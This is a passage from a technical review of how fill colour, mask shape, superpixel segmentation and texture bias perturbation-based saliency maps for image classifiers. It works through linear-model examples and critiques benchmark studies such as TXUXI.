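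Khan and colleagues also proved bounds for occlusion and Shapley values, with an extra factor of 2 because those scores are differences between two outputs. In their experiments, however, RISE was less stable than SHAP and CXPlain, a method that estimates the effect of removing single features. This is probably because plain RISE gives irrelevant pixels the model's mean output, which can change from one input to the next, whereas exact occlusion scores and Shapley values for those pixels stay at zero. For neural networks, they used a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, so that comparison isn't purely between model-agnostic methods.

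Khan and colleagues also trained networks under a constraint that keeps $L$ small, and the explanations became more stable, as the theorem predicts. But the networks being explained became less accurate. Under the strongest constraint, test accuracy fell from 98% to 81% on handwritten digits and from 50% to 33% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Khan and colleagues warn that robustness can conflict with correctness.

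## Why do brightness and fill colour change the map?

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP all compare a picture with copies in which some pixels are replaced by a fill value. If a pixel already has that value, hiding it changes nothing. A pixel's score therefore depends on how far its brightness is from the fill value, as well as on how the model uses it.

### A model with three pixels

Suppose that a model adds up weighted pixel values, $f(x)=c+\sum_i w_i x_i$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and that hidden pixels take the fill value $b$. Hiding pixel $i$ replaces $w_i x_i$ by $w_i b$ and leaves the other terms alone, so its occlusion score is

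$$\phi_i = f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}) = w_i(x_i-b).$$

Hiding pixel $i$ changes the output by the same amount whatever values the other pixels have. The Shapley value averages this change over all sets of visible pixels, so it also equals $w_i(x_i-b)$. LIME gives the same score if it doesn't penalise large coefficients or limit the number of parts, because the output is exactly linear in the mask.

The table gives the scores of three pixels with weight 1.

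| Pixel value | Black fill, $b=0$ | Mid-grey fill, $b=0.5$ | White fill, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Changing the fill colour changes the pixels' scores even when the model and picture stay the same. With black fill, the brightest pixel has the largest absolute score and the darkest has the smallest. With mid-grey fill, the brightest and darkest pixels tie for the largest absolute score, and the middle pixel scores zero. White fill reverses the black-fill ranking.

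When the weights differ, the fill colour can also change the order of pixels by signed score. For example, one pixel might have weight 2 and value 0.5, and another weight 1 and value 0.8. With black fill, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.8, but with mid-grey fill they score 0 and 0.3.

Nonlinear models can produce the same zero. If a region matches the fill, masking it doesn't change the picture, so its occlusion and Shapley values are zero however much the model relies on it. With black fill, for example, the map shows no importance on a black cat's fur, even if the network recognises the cat by its fur. A patch that extends past the cat also blackens the surroundings and erases the cat's outline, so the map may show a halo of importance around the cat but none on the cat itself.

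For RISE with black fill, consider the masks that keep pixel $i$. That pixel contributes $w_ix_i$ every time, and each other pixel contributes $p\,w_jx_j$ on average, where $p$ is the keep rate. The score is therefore

$$S(i)=c+p\sum_j w_jx_j+(1-p)\,w_ix_i.$$

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for $p=0.5$. The first two terms are the model's mean output over all masks, which is the score of an irrelevant pixel. With $c=0$ and $p=0.5$, the three pixels score 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15, and an irrelevant pixel scores 0.75.

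For a general fill value $b$, the last term becomes $(1-p)\,w_i(x_i-b)$, and the mean output changes too. Under mid-grey fill, the scores are 1.35, 1.50 and 1.65, compared with 1.50 for an irrelevant pixel. The middle pixel now looks irrelevant, and the dark pixel looks less important than an irrelevant one.

Averaging signed scores over several fills moves the blind spot but doesn't remove it. The average score is $w_i(x_i-\bar b)$, where $\bar b$ is the average fill, so it is zero for pixels whose brightness equals $\bar b$. Adding the absolute scores for black and white fill removes the blind spot, since $|w_i|x_i+|w_i|(1-x_i)=|w_i|$, and this sum is 1 in each row of the table. The method is exact only for a linear model, and it measures how strongly a pixel could influence the output rather than how much it contributes in this picture.

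### Contrast, distance from the fill, and confidence

As a shape's contrast falls, as in the series by Huang and colleagues, the shape becomes more like its background. If the fill is a similar shade to the background, the shape also becomes more like the fill. The network's confidence usually falls too. Any of these changes could weaken the map.

An experimenter can separate the effects of the object's contrast with the background and its contrast with the fill by giving the object, background and fill each a brightness of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. In nine of the 27 combinations, the object matches the background, so the picture is blank and can be used for comparison. Across the other 18, the sizes of the two contrasts have a correlation of 0.11. If the fill always matches the background, the correlation is 1.

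The table shows six combinations for two simple models. One outputs the brightness at the object's position, and the other outputs the absolute difference between that brightness and the background's. The scores are for an occlusion patch that covers the object exactly.

| Object | Background | Fill | Difference from background | Difference from fill | Score, brightness model | Score, contrast model |
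|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In the first two rows, where the fill matches the background, the models get identical scores although they work differently. The third row uses the same picture as the first, but its darker fill doubles the brightness model's score and reduces the contrast model's score to zero. The contrast model's score falls because the model responds to the dark patch, which stands out from the background as much as the bright object did.

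Changing only the fill doesn't affect the picture, so the contrast and the model's confidence stay the same, and any difference between the maps comes from the fill, apart from sampling noise. Changing only the background keeps the difference between the object and the fill constant but alters the contrast and probably the confidence. The model's recorded outputs can be used to separate the effects of contrast and confidence. Four of the object-background pairs have the same contrast, 0.3, but a trained network may be more confident about some of them than others. It may also be almost certain at contrasts of both 0.3 and 0.6, which would allow a comparison where the contrast differs but the confidence doesn't.

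The nine empty pictures show the effect of the patch alone. On an empty background with brightness 0.5, a patch with brightness 0.8 raises the contrast model's output from 0 to 0.3, so occlusion gives that location a score of −0.3 even though the patch covers only background.

### The constant-shift test of 2017

Software also represents colours as numbers, and the same number can stand for different colours. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used this to test explainers in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the biases in the first layer to compensate. The second network had the same weights and gave the same output for each shifted digit as the first gave for the original, so both were 98.3% accurate. They required an explainer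 to return the same map for both.

Raw gradients passed, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which trace the patterns that activate a network. Three methods failed: the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients with a reference image of zeros, and LRP. Integrated gradients passed when the reference was the darkest value in the data set, because that value moved with the shift. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from the data, also passed. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's maps over noisy copies of the input, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

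Kindermans and colleagues then added a picture to the input instead of a single number, first a checkered box and later a hand-drawn cat. Integrated gradients failed even with the black reference, and the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit. Of the methods that compare the input with a reference, only PatternAttribution still passed.

All these methods are white-box, so the results for occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP have to be derived from their definitions. If the fill shifts together with the picture, every masked picture for the second network corresponds to one for the first and gets the same output. The maps are then identical, provided that the explainer uses the same masks and, for LIME, the same superpixels. If the fill stays at 0, it is black for the first network and white for the second, so the white strokes of the second network's digits match the fill and score zero.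 A uniform fill also fails when the shift is a picture of a cat, because the score becomes $w_i(x_i+m_i-b)$, which includes the cat's pixels $m_i$.

The fill colour can change by accident. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training images before they run the network. Multiplying a region by zero before that step makes it black, while multiplying it by zero afterwards makes it the average colour.

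### The mask as part of the picture

Fill colour matters even when no part of the picture matches it, because a patch creates an out-of-distribution image, one unlike the network's training data. A network can still be confident about such images. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite earlier studies in which a digit classifier was 91% confident about an image of pure noise. A drop in output after masking may therefore come from the loss of the hidden content, the presence of the patch, or both.

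In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found an example in which hiding any small part of a photograph made convolutional networks choose the wrong class. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask. As a result, LIME's explanations could become inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

In pictures of simple shapes, a network can treat the edges of a patch as evidence for a class. A grey square on a white background has straight sides and corners, like a triangle but unlike a circle. If the network tells circles from triangles by their corners, placing the square on an empty area near a circle could lower the probability of "circle". Occlusion would then mark the empty area as important.

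In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) measured how much it can matter how an image is hidden. He took pairs of photographs with the same foreground and different backgrounds, and tracked the difference between a model's two outputs as both pictures emerged from the same blurred image. The whole picture sharpened gradually in one version and appeared region by region in the other.

The complete pictures were the same in both versions, but the average size of the output difference along the way was about 1.8 times as large when regions appeared one at a time. The part that agreed in direction with the final difference barely changed, while the part from pairs whose complete pictures gave nearly the same output grew more than fourfold. Ranking the 72 classifiers by total response gave nearly unrelated orders in the two versions, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background change.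 The extra response could have come from unfamiliar images or from uncertainty near a decision boundary, but it didn't reflect a stronger final effect of the background.

### Can an explainer discount unfamiliar pictures?

Qiu and colleagues tried to correct the explainers by training an additional network to give each masked picture an inlier score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on how closely it resembled the most similar class in the training data. The original photograph gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0. The corrected versions, RISE⁺, OCCLUSION⁺ and LIME⁺, multiply the model's output for each masked picture by $s$.

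The table shows the 2021 results for two sets of photographs, ImageNet and the smaller Pascal VOC. The first number in each cell is for the original explainer and the second is for the corrected one. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for pointing.

| Data and classifier | RISE, deletion | RISE, pointing | Occlusion, deletion | Occlusion, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
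| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116 → 0.113 | 95.8% → 97.0% | 0.179 → 0.152 | 93.3% → 95.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 → 0.112 | 97.8% → 98.1% | 0.125 → 0.134 | 93.5% → 94.7% |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187 → 0.212 | 87.6% → 88.8% | 0.183 → 0.251 | 85.5% → 80.7% |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 → 0.136 | 95.3% → 94.0% | 0.098 → 0.159 | 88.1% → 84.1% |

The correction worsened deletion scores in five of the eight comparisons and pointing scores in three. Qiu and colleagues also report a score called Deletion⁺, on which the corrected explainers did better in all eight comparisons. But Deletion⁺ favours the corrected explainers because it multiplies the model's outputs by the same inlier score they use.

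The OCCLUSION⁺ formula has its own flaw. It can give a positive score to an irrelevant patch, because the score $f(x)-s\,f(x_{\setminus p})$ multiplies the output for the covered image by the inlier score $s$. Suppose the output is 0.9 and stays at 0.9 when the patch covers an irrelevant piece of background, but the inlier score falls to 0.8. Ordinary occlusion correctly gives 0, while OCCLUSION⁺ gives 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18.

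All three corrected methods have a second problem. Covering an object makes the picture less similar to any class, so the inlier score falls most where the additional network detects the object. Better pointing may therefore come from that network's ability to locate objects rather than from the model being explained.

The correction helped most with what Qiu and colleagues call degradation, where the output hardly depends on the mask and RISE returns nearly the same map for every photograph. This affected 7.4% of photographs. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the correction raised pointing accuracy in this group from 79% to 95%.

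A correction that takes less computation may be enough to remove the repeated pattern. The version of RISE in Qiu and colleagues' paper adds up the masks, weighted by the outputs. If every output is the same, the sum is proportional to the average mask, with bright spots wherever the masks happened to leave the picture visible more often. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes dividing by the expected mask to correct for this. Dividing by the actual average of the masks instead, as in the earlier calculation of sampling noise, gives a flat map when the output is constant. Qiu and colleagues compared RISE⁺ only with plain RISE, so their results don't show how much the inlier score adds beyond this correction.

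Thirty-nine people also compared original and corrected maps, and they preferred the corrected ones for all three explainers. However, the maps came from photographs for which the two maps visibly differed, and the participants could not know which parts of the image the network used.

### Blur, average colours and generated content

Another approach is to choose a fill that looks less artificial. Each common choice misses some kinds of region, because a region scores zero if the fill reproduces it.

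| Fill | What stays visible in the hidden region | What the explainer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the data set | Nothing specific to this picture | Regions that happen to have that colour |
| Average colour of the region itself | Overall colour | A model's reliance on colour |
| Blurred copy | Coarse shapes and brightness | The middle of large, uniform objects |
| Generated content | Whatever the surroundings predict | Background that the generator restores |

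Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. In the linear model, a pixel's score is then its weight times its difference from that average. A uniform disc much wider than the blur therefore scores zero in the middle and nonzero only near its rim, even if the model gives every pixel the same weight.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searched for small sets of pixels that preserve a network's response when the rest of the picture is blurred. Replacing the blur with grey lowered the probability for one photograph of a spaniel from 0.93 to 0.34, although the sharp pixels were the same. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability fell from 1.00 to 0.26. Either the network was using information left in the blurred surroundings, or the grey was disrupting it, or both.

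In a June 2024 manuscript, Picard and colleagues compared 11 fills on more than 20,000 explanations. They varied the fill used in the deletion and insertion tests and kept the explainers at their default settings. The ranking of explainers by deletion changed considerably with the fill. Fills that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data, and none of the existing fills avoided this trade-off. The network also confidently assigned classes to most images that contained only fill, so uniform images were not neutral.

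One proposed fill produces zero activity in the network's last layer before the output. It gave a better balance, but finding it requires access to the network's internals, so a user who has only inputs and outputs cannot construct it.

Picard and colleagues also proved that the best explainer for a linear model changes with the fill in the test. With zeros, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible deletion score. With random noise added to the pixels, the best order depends only on the weights and no longer on the pixel values, so they name the raw gradient as optimal. (Their noise lies between 0 and 1 and raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so by their own formula the best order would start with the most negative weights, the reverse of the one they give.)

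Generated content looks the most natural, but it can restore the evidence that the fill is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If a generator fills a hidden patch of snow with more snow, the husky score doesn't change and the snow looks irrelevant. If it replaces the dog with snow, the score may even rise. Generated fills are therefore safest when the model ignores the background, but users often need the map to find out whether it does.

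*Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared LIME with two versions that use generated fills, LIME-G and LILI. Its quality score is based on the smallest rectangular crop that contains the important superpixels, and lower is better. LIME averaged −1.625 and LIME-G −1.637, a negligible difference given that the middle half of LIME's scores spanned 1.119. LILI did best on most measures when its masks extended three pixels past each superpixel. A wider mask may also hide the rim that would otherwise reveal the object's outline, though the score doesn't measure this directly.

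*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box method that measures how much a concept such as "smiling" affects a model by hiding the relevant region and recording the change in output. For each picture, the method tries seven fills, including black, white, blur and an average colour, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to a separate vision-language model. White is useful for concepts that are already nearly black. But a region where the vision-language model no longer detects the concept may still contain evidence that the model being explained can use. The method also averages scores over up to 50 pictures, whose fills may differ, so the average can combine comparisons with black, white and blur.

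Researchers who train the network themselves can add pictures with patches to the training set, much as Hesse and colleagues added pictures of birds with parts missing. The maps then describe a network that may use different features from one trained only on complete pictures.

### Is the fill part of the question?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a change in the map is not an error. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a reference value specifies what the explainer compares the input with. On this view, we should expect black and grey fill to give different maps, because each map shows how the output would differ if a region were replaced with that particular colour.

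*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values for networks that model physical fields, takes this position. It advises authors to report the fill because maps for different fills need not be correlated. It compared filling with zeros to filling with each input's own average on two physical problems, and judged each explainer against the Shapley values for its own fill. The choice of fill made no meaningful difference to accuracy, so explainers can be equally accurate for two fills even if the maps look different. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of numbers seldom have a neutral reference value, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the explanation.

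The reply works well when the fill represents a state that the user cares about. On maps of defects in silicon wafers, 0 stands for background, so setting a defective spot to 0 removes the local evidence of a defect. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* used this fill for its main deletion tests and repeated them with a blur. Under the blur, one network's explanations fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. The study suggests that blurring can leave enough of a defect for the classifier to stay confident, so a saliency map that marked the right spot would score badly. Zero is the better fill here because it replaces the defect with background.

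This reply works less well when someone reads the map as a list of the parts that the model relies on. Covering the black cat's fur with black has no effect, but the network may still use the fur. The reply also doesn't cover the network's response to the mask's edges. Occlusion may measure exactly what happens when a grey square appears in a picture, but the user wants to know what would happen if the object were absent. Placing a patch on an empty part of the picture helps to distinguish the two, since any change in output there comes from the patch.

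Comparisons between explainers also need a common fill. If one map uses black and another uses grey, the two can differ even when both are correct. A map and the ground truth used to test it can differ for the same reason. Lei You reports that KernelSHAP's ranking of image patches had a correlation of 0.447 with a target on ImageNet that removed patches the same way KernelSHAP did. On FunnyBirds, where the target changed the parts by a different method, the correlation was 0.299. The pictures differed too, so it is uncertain how much of the gap came from the removal method, but Lei You kept the ImageNet result separate from the other explainers' results because KernelSHAP had in effect used the test's own procedure.

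## What happens when the object or background has texture?

The correct saliency map depends on which of three roles texture plays in the image. Texture can define the class, as stripes do for a network that distinguishes zebras from horses. A correct map then highlights the striped surface. Texture on the object can also be irrelevant, like stripes on a circle when the network only has to distinguish circles from crosses. If the network doesn't use the stripes, the map for a striped circle should match the map for a plain one. Texture can also be in the background, which a correct map leaves blank unless the network uses it, for instance to cancel noise in the object.

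Occlusion may miss texture as a cue. If a network identifies a zebra only by its stripes, and a small piece of the pattern is enough, every small patch scores zero because covering it leaves enough stripes visible.

Texture can also change a black-box saliency map even when the network treats plain and textured objects alike. The texture may change the regions that the explainer hides, or hiding a textured area may change more of what the network detects than hiding a plain one would.

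### Superpixels follow the texture

LIME's standard software uses the Quickshift algorithm to group pixels into superpixels by colour and position. Stripes add colour borders, so they can change the superpixels. Suppose that a program outputs 1 only when a whole square is visible, whether the square is plain or striped. If the square is plain, Quickshift may put it in one superpixel, which scores 1 with both LIME and KernelSHAP. If the square has eight stripes and each becomes a superpixel, each stripe scores 1/8 with KernelSHAP and about 1/128 with LIME, by Garreau and Mardaoui's formula.

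The control uses a fixed grid instead of superpixels. If the grid divides the square into four cells, KernelSHAP gives each cell a score of 1/4 and LIME gives each 1/8, whether the square is plain or striped. So if the maps for the plain and striped squares differ with superpixels but not with the grid, the superpixels caused the difference.

The grid test also needs a fixed fill colour. By default, as Garreau and Mardaoui explain, the software fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's own average colour. For a linear model with pixel weights $w_u$, superpixel $j$ then scores

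$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j} w_u\,(x_u-\bar x_j),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of its pixels and $\bar x_j$ is their average value. A plain superpixel scores exactly zero whatever its weights. A striped one with pixel values 0, 1, 0, 1 and weights 1, 2, 1, 2 scores 1. With equal weights, the same stripes score 0. Texture can thus lower a LIME score by splitting the object, or raise it from zero by making the object differ from its fill.

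Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much the choice of units matters, using scanned pages rather than textured objects. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify documents and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They always filled masked regions with black and changed only the segmentation. They compared two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with a grid and with boxes drawn around the text by character-recognition software. In the table, consistency is the rank correlation between repeated runs.

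| Units | Consistency | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

If LIME ranked the regions at random, insertion and deletion would have the same average score, because inserting regions in a random order is the same as deleting them in a random order in reverse. With Quickshift, the two scores differed by only 0.007, so the ranking was barely better than random by this measure.

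The number of regions explains part of the difference between the segmentations. Telnoff and colleagues found that consistency falls as the number of regions grows, and in the last row of the table the fine grid is less consistent than SLIC. The 4 × 4 grid may therefore do better than Quickshift because it has only 16 regions, not because they are regular. A fair control would use a grid with about as many cells as there are superpixels.

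Telnoff and colleagues also found a case where superpixels seemed to hide a cue. Networks trained on these documents often rely on a printed identification code. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, LIME ranked it in the top five in only 5 of those 15. They suggest that SLIC merges the small code with the surrounding page. Because they chose the 15 documents by the text-box result, the comparison somewhat favours text boxes.

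Earlier work supports this. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) found that the areas LIME marked on biological images varied strongly with the superpixel algorithm. The areas marked using Quickshift agreed least with those a person had marked, although the network need not have used the person's areas. *LIMEcraft* (2021) states that automatic superpixels make LIME particularly sensitive to noise, which is in effect a very fine texture.

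### Hiding texture removes more than hiding a plain area

RISE and occlusion hide regions whose shapes don't depend on the image, so the colour borders that texture adds don't change those regions. Texture can still affect their saliency maps by changing the model's output.

A model that adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels works like a crude edge detector. On a strip of eight uniform grey pixels it outputs 0, and covering the middle four with the same grey leaves the output at 0. On a strip of eight pixels that alternate between black and white it outputs 7, and the same grey patch lowers the output to 3. Occlusion therefore gives the covered pixels a score of 0 on the plain strip and 4 on the striped one. Both scores are correct because this model does use the edges.

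Saliency maps are harder to interpret when a network needs edges only to find an object's outline. Its edge detectors may also respond to texture, so covering some of the texture changes the input to later layers. This can change the output even though the texture is irrelevant to the class.

As a control, the experimenter can run the network on the texture alone, first unmasked and then with each mask. A network that counts shapes should output zero every time. If a mask on bare texture raises the output to 0.1, a change of 0.1 near an object is weak evidence about the object. This control can't detect effects that require both object and texture, so the experimenter should also mask parts of the background in the complete picture.

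### TXUXI: the same shapes on three backgrounds

TXUXI, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues released in 2023, puts the circles, squares and crosses of AIXI on textured backgrounds. In the first set, every image has the same background, a regular pattern of lines with pixel values of 0 or 1. In the second, every image has the same wood texture as its background. The third set takes its backgrounds from 5,640 textures in a public collection.

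They trained the same convolutional architecture separately on each set and obtained nearly perfect predictions. They then ran thirteen explainers with default settings and compared the maps with the weights of the shapes. Each cell below gives the mean earth mover's distance (lower is better), followed by the mean sum of minima (higher is better).

| Explainer | Lines | One wood texture | 5,640 textures |
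|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-agnostic** | | | |
| LIME | 0.460 / 0.025 | 0.387 / 0.010 | 0.394 / 0.015 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.442 / 0.031 | 0.310 / 0.017 | 0.281 / 0.041 |
| RISE | 0.913 / 0.031 | 0.823 / 0.017 | 0.302 / 0.039 |
| **Gradient and backpropagation** | | | |
| Gradient | 0.074 / 0.061 | 0.056 / 0.047 | 0.030 / 0.119 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.035 / 0.060 | 0.032 / 0.068 | 0.019 / 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.053 / 0.099 | 0.032 / 0.094 | 0.022 / 0.202 |
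| DeepLIFT | 0.075 / 0.048 | 0.036 / 0.095 | 0.032 / 0.143 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.073 | 0.030 / 0.144 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 / 0.027 | 0.322 / 0.020 | 0.249 / 0.025 |
| **Activation maps** | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 / 0.084 | 0.313 / 0.029 | 0.256 / 0.038 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.263 / 0.076 | 0.346 / 0.029 | 0.306 / 0.035 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.257 / 0.075 | 0.370 / 0.030 | 0.339 / 0.034 |
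| SIDU | 0.908 / 0.032 | 0.819 / 0.016 | 0.719 / 0.029 |

ScoreCAM and SIDU also hide parts of the image, but they build their masks from the network's internal activations, so they aren't model-agnostic.

The gradient and backpropagation methods, except SmoothGrad, had much lower distances than LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE on all three sets. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that backpropagation methods are more faithful to the model, though noisier, and that methods that hide parts of the image perform poorly.

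Every explainer looks worse on the sum of minima, where the best score was only 0.245 out of 1. A flat map would score at most the fraction of the picture that the shapes cover, but the study didn't include one, so readers can't tell whether a score of 0.03 beats an uninformative map. TXUXI would have benefited from such a reference. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) used three dummy explainers, including random maps, for this purpose when they compared 14 scores in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*.

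### Did the default settings cause LIME's poor scores?

LIME's default fill could explain much of the problem. The shapes in AIXI are uniformly bright, so a superpixel that exactly covers one has the same colour as its fill and scores zero. LIME would therefore do worst when its superpixels matched the shapes most closely. This explanation assumes that the study used the default fill, because it doesn't list its settings. Rerunning LIME with a fixed fill colour would test the explanation.

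The TXUXI experiments may have used too few masks for KernelSHAP. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 25 in their 2026 study of silhouettes. If the TXUXI experiments also used 25, KernelSHAP could not have determined a separate score for each superpixel in an image with more than 25 superpixels, because a linear fit to 25 outputs cannot determine more than 25 coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui counted an average of about 60 Quickshift superpixels per photograph.

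LIME's results on AIXI show how much its settings can matter. When Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made LIME hide whole objects in every combination, its distances from the ground truth for trained networks were between 0.07 and 0.09. On TXUXI, default LIME's distances were between 0.39 and 0.46. The backgrounds also differ, so the settings may not explain the whole gap. Nobody has reported running the object-by-object version on TXUXI, which would test this directly.

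### Can a mask look like another shape?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the hiding methods' poor results partly to out-of-distribution images. RISE's distance fell from 0.913 on the lines to 0.302 on the varied textures, and they suggest this was because the third network had learned to ignore backgrounds, so masks affected it less.

This is plausible, and the task gives a more specific reason to expect a problem. In the first two sets, the background changes only where a shape covers it, so an interruption in the lines is good evidence of a shape. A uniform square patch over the lines may look like another square, and the network's task includes counting squares. A change in output after masking would then be a real response to an apparent new object, and the explainer would report it correctly.

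The scores alone cannot confirm either account, because the network changed along with the background. The gradient methods also improved on the third set. Guided Backprop's sum of minima, for example, rose from 0.068 on the wood texture to 0.245 on the third set. Running each network on its bare background with one patch added would show whether it counts the patch as a shape. Training on pictures with patches would show whether the scores improve once masks are familiar.

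The study also gives a more basic reason for the poor results. Hiding parts of the input shows how changing it affects the output, but in the study's view, an explanation should identify what made the original input produce its output. This objection would apply to hiding methods even with perfect masks, but it is hard to reconcile with the use of LIME, which also hides parts of the input, to validate the ground truth.

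### Does the distance measure location?

RISE's distance of 0.913 on the lines is too large to come from location alone. If the diagonal of a square picture counts as a distance of 1, a flat map is at most 0.54 from any ground truth. That maximum occurs when the ground truth is concentrated in one corner, because the average pixel is 0.54 diagonals from a corner. A concentrated map could reach 0.913 only if nearly all its importance lay in the corner opposite the shapes. Since the standard deviation was only 0.014, this would have to happen in nearly every picture, which it cannot when the shapes have random positions.

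The formula for the distance may explain this. It adds two terms. The first measures how much importance must be moved, and how far, to make the maps match. The second is the difference between the two maps' totals, multiplied by the length of the longest possible move. The second term would be zero if both maps summed to 1, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues imply by calling the maps probability distributions. The size of RISE's distance suggests that the totals were unequal. If so, the positive values that RISE by definition gives to irrelevant pixels increased its distance. Maps with only a few bright pixels would also have scored better, even if some of those pixels were in the wrong place.

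The ranking of the two families can reverse under another score. In the 2026 silhouette experiment by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, LIME came last on the sum of minima but first on the ranking score. The raw gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients led on the sum of minima with 0.38 but scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on the ranking score, close to chance. LIME also came first on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one map is used in place of another, so lower is better. It scored 1.22, against about 1.9 for the gradient methods.

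The gradient methods' lead on the sum of minima is also uncertain. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.43, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Many pictures must therefore have scored near 0 and many others near 1.

LIME's success on the silhouettes doesn't show that it would do well on TXUXI, because the silhouettes had no texture and LIME used black fill. But it shows that two scores aren't enough to support the claim about backpropagation methods. The TXUXI study used no score based only on ranking.

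### Synthetic lesions in noise and brain scans

*Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of pictures that differed only in their background. One set used Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and the other used slices of real brain scans. In both sets, pictures of the first class had no lesions, while pictures of the second class had two circular lesions in the upper half of the brain area, each 10 pixels across and with an intensity of 30%. The lesion positions were identical in the two sets, and the noise was cropped to the same brain outlines.

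Each set had 42,000 training, 6,000 validation and 12,000 test images of 140 × 192 pixels. Three training runs on each set gave an average test accuracy of 98.3% with noise backgrounds and 94.2% with brain scans. The maps for the best network on each background were then compared with the lesion positions on 200 test images.

The study's eight explainers all use the network's internals, so none of them is a black-box method. They are the raw gradient, two versions of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), DeConvNet, Guided Backprop, PatternNet and PatternAttribution.

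How well the saliency methods worked depended on whether the background was a brain scan or noise. The raw gradient did relatively well on both. One version of LRP did well on brain scans but less well on noise, while PatternNet did better on noise. Guided Backprop, DeConvNet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background, though they should have marked only the lesions. The raw gradient, PatternAttribution and one version of LRP also marked nonexistent lesions in images of the healthy class, mostly on brain scans.

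Guided Backprop scored best on TXUXI's varied textures but failed here, which is a reason not to assume that backpropagation methods are reliable as a group. But the two studies used different networks, tasks and scores, and either background could favor a method for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness.

The lesions' visibility may also explain part of the effect. Budding and colleagues multiplied the background by a lesion map, so the same lesion changes bright tissue more than dark tissue. The lower and more variable accuracy on brain scans suggests the lesions were harder to detect there.

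The small size of the lesions also affects the choice of score. Together they cover about 157 of the picture's 26,880 pixels, or 0.6%. If a map ranks 5% of the background above both lesions and the rest below them, its area under the ROC curve is high, at 0.95, even though about 1,340 of the 1,490 highest-ranked pixels are background. Budding and colleagues noticed that nearly all methods scored well on this measure, and they put more trust in two scores based on precision.

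An experimenter who added occlusion to this experiment would need to record the network's output with one lesion removed before judging the map. Every diseased picture has two lesions, and if the network needs only one of them, each lesion would correctly score zero.

### Texture on the object alone

None of the studies discussed here tests model-agnostic explainers while changing only the object's texture. The AIXI paper offers a starting point, since Miró-Nicolau and colleagues illustrate their method with plain and blue-textured circles and crosses and note that the same picture can be used for a task about shape or one about texture. However, they built data sets only for shape and grey level.

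A suitable experiment would show a single circle or cross, either plain or striped, on a plain background, with all four combinations equally common. The plain objects could have a brightness of 0.8, the stripes 0.6 and 1.0, and the background 0.2. If the fill is also 0.2, plain and striped objects differ from it by the same amount on average. One network would learn to identify the shape and another the surface, both from the same pictures.

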